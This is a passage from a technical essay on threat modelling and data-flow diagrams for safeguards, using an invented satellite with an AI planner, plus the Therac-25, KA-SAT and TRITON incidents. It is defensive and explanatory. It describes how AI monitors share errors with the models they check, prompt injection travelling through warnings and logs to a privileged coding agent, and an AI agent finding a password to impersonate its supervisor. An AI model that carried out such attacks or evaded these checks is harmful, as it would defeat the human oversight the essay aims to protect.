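| Origins it shares with the planner | Mission control, the onboard computer, the figure for the satellite's mass |

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

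The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam with about 100 times the current, and a turntable first had to move a target and a filter into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous strength. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these with software checks. One computer therefore positioned the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam.

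This design fails both tests. Without the check, the program could still turn on the beam. The check also relied on variables in shared memory, which other parts of the program could change while it was running.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and should have checked for edits throughout. But it cleared a flag after the first delay and stopped checking, so it missed her correction. Another part of the program did read the new entry and positioned the turntable for electrons, while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The doctor had prescribed a dose of 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

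The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week when new students were using it. He traced this to the unusual ways they edited their entries. Independent circuits kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison is unusually direct because the same error occurred under two kinds of safeguard. For this error, b was effectively 1 on the Therac-25 and 0 on the Therac-20.

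The Therac-20's circuits also hid the error. Nobody recognised it until after the accidents on the Therac-25, whose designers had reused some of the older machine's routines. If someone had recorded each blown fuse and looked for the cause, they might have found the error earlier. The satellite has a similar weakness, because the command checker doesn't report the commands it rejects.

AECL's calculations show how a team can leave b out without noticing. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining software errors, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch and improved the way the computer sensed the turntable's position. It then claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer,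 although it could not be sure what had caused the accident. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate system to verify the position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one, but AECL did not install it at the time. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns a few months later, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine had malfunctioned, partly because of AECL's safety claim.

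Leveson and Turner argue that the whole system has to be safe despite software errors, because there will always be another bug. They don't object to checks inside the software. *The Therac-25 Incidents* compares their approach with a rule that engineers already follow for hardware, to avoid any single point of failure that could lead to catastrophe. A separate box on the diagram may not make a safeguard independent. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An assessor who sees a box labelled "hardware interlock" should ask what triggers it.

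### One language model checking another

Suppose the satellite team adds a second language model, which reviews each draft before the operator sees it. The design passes the removal test if every draft has to go through the reviewer. The reach test is harder to pass because the reviewer reads text. A draft could carry an instruction from a hostile warning to the reviewer, as in the boundary laundering described earlier, unless the reviewer receives only a list of commands in a fixed format. The command checker avoids this problem because it compares numbers with limits, and a number in a proposal cannot change how it compares them.

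No language model comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that a safeguard be small enough to analyse completely. He considered 300,000 instructions too many, and even a small model has several billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the drafting model, because developers train language models on similar text in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked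 as correct the wrong answers that it would have given itself.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. They measured the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. From this they calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the whole panel:

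effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The results below come from the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88% |
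| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The three models in the third row come from three companies, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They did no better on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where their average accuracy was 71%, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Buying the reviewer from a different supplier therefore may not make it much more independent of the drafting model.

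Correlation has a simple connection to the shared-cause formula. If two models each err in a fraction q of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ, the second model errs in this fraction of the cases where the first one does:

ρ + (1 − ρ)q

This is the same expression as before, with ρ in place of b. For q = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, it comes to about 0.60, so a reviewer that was right 92% of the time would catch only about 40% of the first model's errors.

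The satellite team should not use 0.56 as its value for b, though. These judges all did the same task, whereas drafting a manoeuvre and reviewing one are different tasks. The judges also had only two options, so any two that were both wrong about a pair had to agree. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong label makes every accurate judge appear to err at once. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed when they altered up to 10% of the labels at random, but they did this with the small models, which make many errors of their own. For judges that err on only 8% of pairs, a few wrong labels could account for much of the correlation.

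Other studies make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from one dataset. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge, though it also lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the panel, because weaker judges that tended to err together could outvote it.

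Hossain and colleagues found one combination with few shared errors, a frontier model and a small open model, with a correlation of only 0.07. However, the small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs, and a reviewer that erred this often would overwhelm the operator with false objections. A better second check would be an ordinary program that recalculates the closest approach from the numbers in the warning. It shares no training data with the drafting model, and people can verify it, which is also the reasoning behind Simplex. It would not detect oddities in a draft that nobody had anticipated, so a second language model could still be useful as an extra check that is given little credit.

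### A person who approves

Regulators often rely on a person as the safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats that oversight as a system that someone could attack. It puts the oversight staff as a process in the middle of a data-flow diagram and uses STRIDE to look for threats. It also extends the privilege boundary to include the right to intervene, so the staff have more privilege than the AI because they can correct it or shut it down.

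Their diagram has five of these boundaries:

| Boundary | Side with more privilege | On the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Users and AI system | AI system | Flow 1, from the warning service to the drafting model |
| Users and oversight staff | Oversight staff | Nothing, because the warning service sends nothing to the operator |
| AI system and oversight staff | Oversight staff | Flow 2, from the drafting model to the operator |
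| Oversight staff and their superiors | Superiors | Not drawn |
| Oversight staff and an external advisory board | Oversight staff, because the board has no privileges in the system | Not drawn |

The second row is the most useful for judging independence. In the diagram, users can report problems directly to the staff, and these reports are the only information about the AI's behaviour that doesn't come from the AI. Everything else starts as operating data that the AI sends to the staff, who pass it to their own software to analyse it and help them decide what to do. Ditz and colleagues note that the AI could also send the data straight to the software, and they treat the two arrangements as similar because neither adds a boundary. In both, false data from the AI would mislead the staff and their software together.

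The satellite's operator has this problem with collision warnings. The design passes the removal test, because a draft can reach mission control only through the operator. But the operator sees only the draft, so b is close to 1 for errors such as a misread time of closest approach. Comparing the draft with the original warning, as suggested earlier, would lower b, but this needs a new data flow to bring the warning to the operator's screen.

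A human approver has to see what the AI does, so they can never fully pass the reach test. A more realistic requirement is that the approver has at least one source of information that the AI cannot alter, and that this source works. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had two sources that the machine could not alter, a video picture of the patient and an intercom. On the day of the first accident there, the video was unplugged and the intercom was broken. According to the machine's display, the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed and he received a second shock. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

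Ditz and colleagues also describe attacks that add new arrows to the graph. An attacker could trick a staff member into revealing a password. An AI agent with access to poorly protected tools could find the password on its own and impersonate the person supervising it. For the satellite, either attack would create a route to mission control that bypasses the operator, so the design would no longer pass the removal test. The analysis uses a general model, so it identifies possible attacks but not how often they happen.

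The diagram should also show what happens when the approver is unavailable. In one of their examples, doctors oversee an AI that examines retinal images. An attack on the clinic's network would cut the doctors off from their oversight software. The scanner could keep working on its own, so staff could still examine emergency patients, but without effective oversight. Mission control should instead hold the satellite's drafts until an operator can respond.

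The drafting model could also influence the limits file through the operator, who both reads the drafts and sets the limits. The team could instead give permission to change the limits to a second person, who works from engineering data and never sees the drafts. That person would need a separate account and the separate uplink key suggested earlier.

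## What goes wrong when maintenance access is left out

The hasty drawing leaves out the supplier's engineers, who can log in to mission control even if a second person with a separate account and key controls the limits. People with maintenance access often have more power than anyone who runs the system day to day, because they can replace a program that an operator can only send commands to.

### Why teams leave it out

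Suppose the supplier's engineers use their link for two hours a month, or about 0.3% of the time. A team that drew whatever was happening at a random moment would almost certainly miss it. The link also belongs to the supplier's support department, which runs it under a contract that the mission's engineers drawing the diagram may never have read.

Diagrams can miss other connections too. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which gives guidance on connecting industrial equipment. It warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may not appear on the network diagrams, and that a supplier's product may contain undocumented devices that change how the plant connects to the outside.

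A team may also leave maintenance out on purpose, to keep the diagram readable. Administrators can reach almost everything, so showing their access adds an arrow to nearly every box and obscures the few arrows that explain how the system works. A reviewer who knows that an administrator can change anything still doesn't know whether a faulty planner could fire the thrusters during normal operation. A diagram of normal operation is better for checking this, because a planner that fails by accident does not log in to the support link.

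Maintenance access can reasonably go on a separate diagram, but it still needs to be drawn. The FDA already recommends a separate view of how updates reach a medical device. If both diagrams use the same names and flow numbers, the main one needs only a small mark, such as an M, beside each component that someone can change through a maintenance route. The team still has to combine the two diagrams when it judges a safeguard, because a route can start on one and end on the other.

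### The support link and the two tests

So far the supplier has maintained only mission control. Suppose it also wrote the command checker and maintains the planner's model, and the mission lets the supplier's engineers send new versions of both to the satellite. This is convenient because one company can make sure the two still work together.

The arrangement adds flow 19, which carries new software to the checker. The engineers have asked for two more flows. Flow 20 sends down a diagnostic log of the planner's decisions, which they need when a model behaves oddly. Flow 21 lets mission control send commands straight to flight control, because otherwise the satellite couldn't act on any command if the checker crashed.

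The maintenance diagram can be a plain list of arrows:

```
[Supplier] --17: updates, settings, debugging--> (Mission control)
(Mission control) --18: logs--> [Supplier]

(Mission control) --15: model updates--> =Model store= --16--> (Planner)
(Mission control) --19: new checker software--> (Command checker)
(Mission control) --21: direct commands--> (Flight control)
(Planner) --20: diagnostic log--> (Mission control)
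```

The removal test shows whether any route to flight control bypasses the checker, and the reach test shows whether any route leads to something the checker depends on, including its own software. When the diagram includes maintenance access, both tests should also trace routes from the supplier, because whoever writes the planner's model decides what the planner will propose.

| Starting point | Removal test | Reach test |
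|---|---|---|
| Planner, normal operation only | Passes | Passes |
| Planner, with maintenance | Fails, by flows 20 and 21 | Fails, by flows 20 and 19 |
| Supplier, with maintenance | Fails, by flows 17 and 21 | Fails, by flows 17 and 19 |

The planner's failures are less serious than the supplier's, because a log entry does not make mission control send a command. The tests follow arrows regardless of how strong each influence is. But an engineer who sees hundreds of refused proposals in the log may decide that the checker is too strict and send up a looser version, when the fault was in the planner.

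The supplier's routes work without anyone making a mistake. Someone who controls the link can install a model that proposes dangerous burns and a checker that accepts them, or bypass both through flow 21. The satellite's radio software would accept every message, because mission control sends them all under the same uplink key. Even without flows 19 and 21, the supplier would have failed the reach test, because mission control can also replace the limits file.

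### One compromise in ten years

Suppose someone takes over the link once in ten years on average. This figure is invented, like the others for the satellite. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, so the rate is:

1 / 87,660 ≈ 0.000011 per hour

The earlier calculation assumed that the checker and the planner shared no cause of failure, which gave a residual rate of 0.00001 hazardous commands per hour. The link alone adds slightly more than that. The table counts each takeover as one hazardous command and shows the effect of the team's attempted improvements.

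| Case | Rate from the planner | Rate from the link | Average time between hazardous commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link left out of the calculation | 0.00001 | Not counted | 11 years |
| Link included | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 5 years |
| Link included, checker misses a tenth as many | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 9 years |
| Link included, but open only 24 hours a year | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 | 11 years |
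| Both improvements | 0.000001 | 0.00000003 | 111 years |

A team that left out the link would believe that the better checker had raised the average from 11 years to 114. The true average would be 9 years, which is worse than the team's original estimate.

The rows with limited opening hours show the best case, in which an attacker tries at random times and can get in only while the link is open. Someone who has stolen an engineer's password can instead wait for the next session.

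Counting a takeover as one hazardous command also understates the risk. An intruder can send many commands and time them to do the most harm, such as at the start of a long gap between contacts, whereas a faulty planner makes mistakes at arbitrary times. Over a five-year mission, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

### KA-SAT, 2022

On 24 February 2022, an attacker cut off tens of thousands of satellite broadband modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat, which owns the network, describes the attack in its *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*. The attacker entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised people reach an internal network from outside. From there, the attacker reached the network's "trusted management segment", and then the part that staff used to operate the network. The attacker then sent legitimate management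 commands to a large number of home modems at once, which left them unable to connect. According to Aerospace America, two outside investigations also found that the attacker came in through the VPN appliance.

Viasat's staff were already dealing with another attack, which began shortly after 3 a.m. UTC when modems in Ukraine started flooding the network with hostile traffic. Staff worked to force those modems offline. At about 4:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe began to drop off the network, and within 45 minutes they were offline. A reviewer with a diagram of the broadband service might well have foreseen the flood, because it came from customers' equipment. But such a diagram could easily omit the operator's side, where the management commands came from. Viasat does not describe its diagrams in this account, so readers can't tell whether they showed the route those commands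 took.

The management side also involved two companies. Viasat had bought the satellite and its ground equipment in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, still ran the ground operations under a transition agreement. During such a handover, each company could reasonably assume the other's diagram covers remote access.

Checking the sender would not have helped the modems much, because the commands came from the place that was supposed to send them. The invented satellite has the same weakness because it relies on a single uplink key.

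Viasat found no evidence of damage to the satellite or tampering with the usual software updates. A factory reset could restore the modems, but shipping new ones was often the quickest way to reconnect customers, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the time it published its account. The team running the hypothetical satellite could not ship a replacement, so it should keep the known-good model and the safe-state software in memory that mission control cannot overwrite. Otherwise, an intruder who damaged the system could also erase what the team needs to recover it.

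### TRITON, 2017

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers form a safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down in an emergency. The attackers installed malware called TRITON to take control of this system.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) traces the attackers' route from the plant's office network to its industrial network and then to the safety system. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017), the security company FireEye found that the attackers had remote access to an engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program the safety controllers. Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports the US indictment's allegation that they reached the workstation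 through a historian, a server that collects and stores the plant's logs.

```
Office network --> Historian --> Engineering workstation --> Safety controllers
```

The safety controllers would look independent on a diagram of normal operation because they run without the workstation. Engineers use it only to program the controllers, so this direct connection to the safeguard is easy to leave out.

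The plant shut down safely mainly through luck, because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant went into its safe state. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) reports that it stayed shut for several days. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two emergency shutdowns and alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to appear normal while it no longer worked. No court had tested the charges when the department announced them.

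ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, says each controller had a physical key switch and the malware could work only with the key in the "PROGRAM" position. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* says the plant had allegedly left it there. The advisory repeats the manufacturer's advice never to leave controllers in that position, to raise an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is turned to it, and to connect the workstations only to the safety network.

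The arrow from the workstation applies only when the key switch allows it. A maintenance diagram should state this condition beside the arrow, along with who holds the key and how anyone would notice that the switch was in the wrong position. Nobody can turn a key on the satellite, so the nearest equivalent is a command that opens the checker to new software for one contact, after which it closes automatically. The command is signed with a key that mission control does not hold.

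As the historian case shows, log access can be risky even though logs flow outwards, because traffic can come back along the same connection. To prevent this, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system.

An attacker may not need to log in. The Department of Justice describes a separate campaign from 2012 to 2014 in which attackers allegedly broke into makers of industrial control software and hid malware in their legitimate updates. It says the attackers infected more than 17,000 devices using this and related methods. On the satellite, such an update would arrive through flow 17, with the link working as intended.

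CISA reports that attackers who broke into US energy companies from 2016 onward took architecture and layout diagrams. A maintenance diagram would also be useful to attackers, because it shows the shortest routes to every safeguard. A team has good reason to limit who can see it, but an assessor who is denied access will have to judge the safeguards without seeing those routes.

### Maintenance routes into an AI system

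The KA-SAT and TRITON incidents involved ordinary computers. An AI system has the same maintenance routes, plus others that a team may not think of as maintenance because they change the system's behavior without changing its program.

| Route | On the satellite | What someone could change through it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Flows 14, 15 and 16 | What the planner proposes in any situation |
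| Prompt and configuration changes | Not drawn yet | How the drafting model treats every later warning |
| Retraining data | Flows 12 and 13, and anyone who can edit the archive | The planner's next model |
| Debug consoles | Flows 17 and 21 | Any component the console reaches, possibly without the usual checks |
| Emergency accounts | Not drawn yet | Anything in mission control, without the usual approval |
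| Log access | Flows 18 and 20 | What maintainers believe about a fault, and the evidence of an attack |

An engineer can read the lines that have changed in a new version of the command checker. Two versions of the planner's model, however, may differ in millions of weights (the model's parameters), and nobody can tell from those numbers what the planner will do differently. A digital signature on the model file confirms who made it, but not how the model behaves. The team could run a new model beside the old one for a few weeks and send its proposals only to a log. This would catch many faults, but not those that appear only in rare conditions.

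A Simplex design makes this uncertainty about the planner acceptable only if the link that updates the planner's weights cannot also replace the checker. Weight updates can be frequent and fairly easy to approve, but checker updates should be rare and hard to approve, so the two should not share a login or a key.

Changes to a prompt can bypass review because they look like edits to a document. An attacker who writes to the warning service depends on the drafting model obeying a remark about a second burn. Someone with access to the prompt file could add the same sentence to the developer's instructions, which CaMeLoT ranks as the most trusted text in the system. The diagram therefore needs a data store for the prompt and an arrow from everyone who can write to it. If the team rented the drafting model from an outside company, that company could replace the model without touching the prompt,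 so it would need an arrow too.

If someone alters images in the archive, the change has no effect in orbit until the pipeline has trained a new model and mission control has sent it up. The archive also stores the planner's behaviour as telemetry, so a repeated mistake that stays within the checker's limits can become a training example for the next version. The record for flow 13 should state who can write to the archive and how far back the team could go to find clean data.

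Logs can carry prompt injection to people with far more privilege than the operator. Suppose the drafting model's logs include the full text of each warning, and one of the supplier's engineers asks an AI coding agent to read them and fix a fault. The agent then reads the hostile remark while it holds the engineer's access. Otherwise, the remark could at most have produced a draft for the operator and the checker to examine, but now it has a possible route to the checker's own software through flows 18, 17 and 19. This example is hypothetical, but it requires only an agent that has a maintainer's login and the weakness that AgentDojo measures.

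### What to record and how to limit each route

NCSC's principles do not cover AI, but most of them apply to these routes with little change. Under the principles, an organisation should write a business case with at least six entries before it designs any connection. The entries below are for the satellite's support link.

| Entry | Support link |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Repair mission control, the planner's model and the command checker |
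| Benefit | The supplier can start work within an hour, without travelling |
| Risk tolerance | No single login may change both the planner and the checker |
| Potential impact of a compromise | Loss of the satellite, or a collision |
| New dependencies | The mission relies on the supplier's staff and network for urgent repairs |
| Senior risk owner | The mission director |

The NCSC suggests setting thresholds in the business case so that people can measure later decisions against them. The entry for risk tolerance sets such a threshold, and the link as described breaches it. Naming an owner also matters, because that person then has to accept the breach or pay to fix it.

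The business case covers why a route exists but not how it works, so the route also needs the same five-entry record as any other flow. For maintenance, it is useful to add two more entries that record when the route is open and what alerts staff if somebody uses it at another time.

The simplest limit is just-in-time access, in which a connection stays off until someone needs it. NCSC also advises that suppliers connect through a broker rather than directly. A broker is an intermediary computer in a separate part of the network that passes the connection on and lets staff monitor it. This makes the broker an obvious target. KA-SAT's attacker came in through a device at the edge of the network, and NCSC stresses that a broker needs regular updates and modern authentication.

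Each engineer should have a personal account with only the permissions the job requires, so that the logs show who did what and the mission can remove people's access when they leave. NCSC also says an administrator's computer should be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages. For the satellite, an engineer's laptop therefore has to be as secure as the command checker. CISA is stricter and tells energy companies not to let suppliers connect their own devices to industrial networks at all.

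Separation of duties, the rule that no one person or system should control every part of a critical function, does most to restore the checker's independence. The supplier could still send a new checker, but the satellite would not run it without a second signature from a mission officer. The officer's key would also have to authorise any command on flow 21, so the support link could deliver a bad checker but not make it run. The officer probably can't judge the code by reading it, so the signature should depend on tests in a simulator that the supplier doesn't maintain.

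Monitoring tends to be weakest during maintenance. NCSC notes that staff may switch off some monitoring rules during planned work to avoid false alarms, and that attackers could use the maintenance process to hide their activity. For example, the satellite team might pause the burn-time monitor while testing the thrusters after an update. The record should give an end time for the pause, and the monitor should restart automatically, because an operator could forget to restart it or the contact could end first.

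Emergency accounts have to bypass normal controls to be useful in an emergency. NCSC calls this "break-glass" access and says any attempt to use it should set off the highest level of alarm. It should not become a routine way to log in, as it easily can when the normal procedure is slow.

The team also needs a plan for cutting off the link. If the supplier reports a break-in, a mission with just-in-time access can block that company and keep its other connections. NCSC suggests checking whether the contract allows a switch from remote support to visits. The supplier's engineers could work at mission control but would have no physical access to the satellite, whose checker may need a repair while the link is closed. The mission should therefore keep its own copy of the checker's source code and have someone on staff who has practised building and sending a new version.

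## Whether diagrams match the system and help assessors

The team can also compare the diagram with the mission's own copy of the checker's source code. The removal test and the reach test follow the arrows on the diagram, which someone usually drew from memory, old documents or a conversation. The system may have changed since then, or it may never have worked that way.

An as-designed diagram shows a system as its authors describe it, while an as-built diagram shows what someone recovers from its code, configuration or network traffic. Abi-Antoun and colleagues built a tool at Microsoft that compares the two.

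### Comparing a design with the code

The tool adapts an older technique called Reflexion Models and works in four steps:

1. An analysis program lists which functions in the finished software call which others.
2. Rules turn these calls into the symbols of a data-flow diagram. For example, a call to a function whose name starts with "Reg" in one Windows library becomes a connection to the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings.
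3. The tool compares the resulting as-built diagram with the as-designed one.
4. A person goes through the differences and corrects the drawing, the rules or, in a few cases, the code. Harmless differences can stay, with a written reason.

Each element then gets one of three results. The satellite examples are invented.

| Result | On the as-designed diagram? | On the as-built diagram? | Example |
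|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Yes | Yes | Mission control sends approved sequences to the command checker |
| Divergent | No | Yes | Mission control accepts logins from the supplier |
| Absent | Yes | No | The command checker never reads the limits file, because a programmer wrote the limits into its code |

A divergence can reveal an entry point nobody has examined. An absence can be just as serious when it concerns a safeguard. In the last row, the operator could send up a lower limit and believe the satellite had adopted it, while the checker kept using the old one.

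Even the diagram of Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows, was incomplete. It showed the game, the player, two files and the Windows graphics software. Comparing it with the compiled code revealed two missing entry points, the Registry and the Game Explorer (a part of Windows that enforces parental controls). The tool also reported the player as absent, presumably because the player is not part of the code, so an assessor who treated every reported absence as an error would have wrongly removed the player from the diagram.

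### Why most of the differences disappeared

The largest comparison covered System A, an unnamed part of an operating system that Microsoft was developing. The team had a detailed diagram for one way of using it. The first few attempts to compare this diagram with the code produced 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences, so 74 of the 85 results were disagreements. On their own, these early results would have made the diagram look almost worthless.

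Most of the disagreements came from the mapping between the code and the diagram. The person who ran the comparison did not know the application and grouped its functions using lists in the program's files. The developer who drew the diagram said these lists were mostly accurate, but that some groups belonged together, some functions were in the wrong group, and some were helpers that no outsider could use as an entry point. The diagram also had a fault. The developer had drawn three processes because his code had three layers, but one process was enough because nothing outside the program could reach the communication between them.

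An hour with this developer and a few emails with another explained every difference. In one set of differences, the diagram showed a process saving its settings in the Registry, but the tool couldn't find that connection because the process launched a second program, which displayed the settings and wrote them to the Registry. This wasn't a security flaw, but Abi-Antoun and colleagues thought the threat model should have mentioned it. The number of differences is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a diagram is.

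System B was a program for DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. Its threat model was so old that it referred to program files that no longer existed, which left little to compare. The tool drew an approximate as-built diagram in a few minutes, and one unexpected arrow on it was more useful than all 74 disagreements in System A. The arrow came from a single call to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security loopholes. The developers agreed to take action.

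Three programs from one company cannot show how often diagrams are wrong. The method also traces calls between functions and mostly infers data flows from those calls, so it would miss two parts of a program that communicate through a shared variable, as parts of the Therac-25's software did.

A diagram can also match the code and still give false reassurance. Abi-Antoun and colleagues describe an encrypted version of telnet, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its developers switched to a new encryption library, which required one bit in each byte of the key to have the right value. The program chose its keys at random. With eight bytes in a key, the chance of getting all eight bits right was:

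(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

The library silently dropped the other keys, and 255 of every 256 sessions used an all-zero key. An arrow labelled "encrypted" would have matched the design and the code, even though the encryption offered almost no protection.

### Recovering a diagram automatically

*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) cites an analysis of about 15,000 architecture diagrams from open-source projects. Developers had never updated 75% of the diagrams. This suggests that few people return to a diagram after drawing it, but the 75% weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the projects may have stopped changing too.

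Software that redraws the diagram after every change would avoid this problem. *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* (Schneider and Scandariato, 2023) presents one such tool, Code2DFD. A microservice application consists of many small programs that communicate over a network. Code2DFD searches their code and configuration for keywords that reveal a database, a login check or a call to another service. When it finds a name a developer made up, it adds the name to its keywords and searches again. It takes about four seconds on average and records which lines of code are the evidence for each symbol in the diagram.

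On ten applications that Schneider and Scandariato had not analysed while developing Code2DFD, the tool had a precision of 0.93 (93% of the items it reported were real) and a recall of 0.85 (it reported 85% of the real items). For security details such as encryption and authorisation, recall fell to 0.75, so an assessor who relied on the diagram would have missed a quarter of them. Recall was lower partly because developers configure these details in many different places.

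A tool can also score well on average but rarely produce a complete diagram. Code2DFD found every data flow in only three of the collection's 17 applications, even though most of the 17 have no more than about a dozen components.

Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, ran nine tools on the same 17 applications. Eight were supposed to find connections between components. Some tools can read only some of the applications, so the totals differ.

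| Tool | Real connections found | Real connections missed | False connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 320 of 385 | 65 | 27 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 279 of 324 | 45 | 432 |
| MicroDepGraph | 124 of 245 | 121 | 2 |
| Two other tools | 4 and 7 of 385 | 381 and 378 | 2 each |
| Three other tools | None | All | None |
| Either Code2DFD or Attack Graph Generator | 373 of 385 | 12 | 412 |

The last row can only be approximate, because two tools together cannot report fewer false connections than one of them alone. Code2DFD may also have had an advantage. Schneider and Scandariato, who helped evaluate the competing tools, had created both Code2DFD and the hand-drawn diagrams used as the answer key, and they had used seven of the applications while developing the tool.

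The comparison ranks the tools by F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Code2DFD came first with 0.86 for everything it tries to find, and the best combination of four tools reached 0.91. An assessor should probably care more about recall, because they can dismiss a false connection in a few minutes but won't examine one that is missing from the diagram. Suppose each false connection takes five minutes to dismiss. The pair in the last row would then take about 34 hours to check across the 17 applications, or two hours each, and would find 53 more real connections than Code2DFD alone. That seems worth the time for a system that can hurt someone.

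Language models can also draw diagrams from code, but the evidence is limited and already old. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of the field, found few studies that start from source code. Sathvika and colleagues tested three models and two agents on 340 open-source projects. Between 74% and 88% of the diagrams failed on completeness, depending on the set-up. Claude Code, a general programming agent, did worst in a sample checked by people, with 20 of its 22 diagrams failing on accuracy. It tended to draw too many code-level components, much as System A's developer did.

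The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5, so its results are weak evidence about current models. A language model judged the completeness of each new diagram by comparing it with the project's own, which came from the same collection where 75% of diagrams had never been updated. A new diagram that correctly showed a recently added component could therefore have been marked down. Only 2% of the original diagrams dealt with security, so the study is also a weak guide to how well a model would draw one for an assessor.

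Some researchers keep the human's design and use software only to check the code against it. Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues (2021), in *Checking security compliance between models and code*, start from a data-flow diagram on which a person has marked the planned security measures. Their software suggests which parts of the code correspond to which symbols, then looks for where the code departs from the plan. This could catch the unused limits file. However, *In Specs we Trust?* (2025) points out that the earlier checks it reviews all assume that a detailed model of the system already exists. This makes the check hardest to use for teams with poor diagrams, who need it most.

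### What code and traffic leave out

Code alone cannot show whether a diagram is complete. According to *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security* (2024), data-flow analysis of source code cannot account for context such as deployment. Code2DFD adds a human user to the diagram whenever it finds a web application or a gateway, because the user does not appear in the code. An engineer who connects under a support contract may leave no trace in the code.

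Configuration files and recorded traffic fill some of these gaps. The table gives the likely result for four of the satellite's flows.

| Flow | Code | Configuration | One week of recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: approved sequences to the command checker | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| 17: the supplier's updates, settings and debugging | Possibly missing | Visible, as an account and a firewall rule | Visible only if the supplier connects that week |
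| 21: direct commands to flight control | Visible | Possibly missing | Missing, unless the checker crashes |
| Edits to the drafting model's prompt | Missing | Visible, in the file's permissions | Visible only if someone edits the prompt |

If the supplier connects once a month for two hours, a week of traffic has about a 23% chance (7/30) of including that session. A month of traffic would include it, but flow 21 might not run at all during the mission. The team therefore needs all three sources and someone to reconcile them.

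### The definitive record

NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which eight agencies from seven countries published in September 2025, describes how an organisation could keep an accurate, up-to-date view of its industrial equipment. The guidance calls this view a definitive record. The record is a collection of documents, of which a diagram is only one. Much of the information probably exists already in equipment lists, design and safety documents, configuration files and the memories of long-serving staff.

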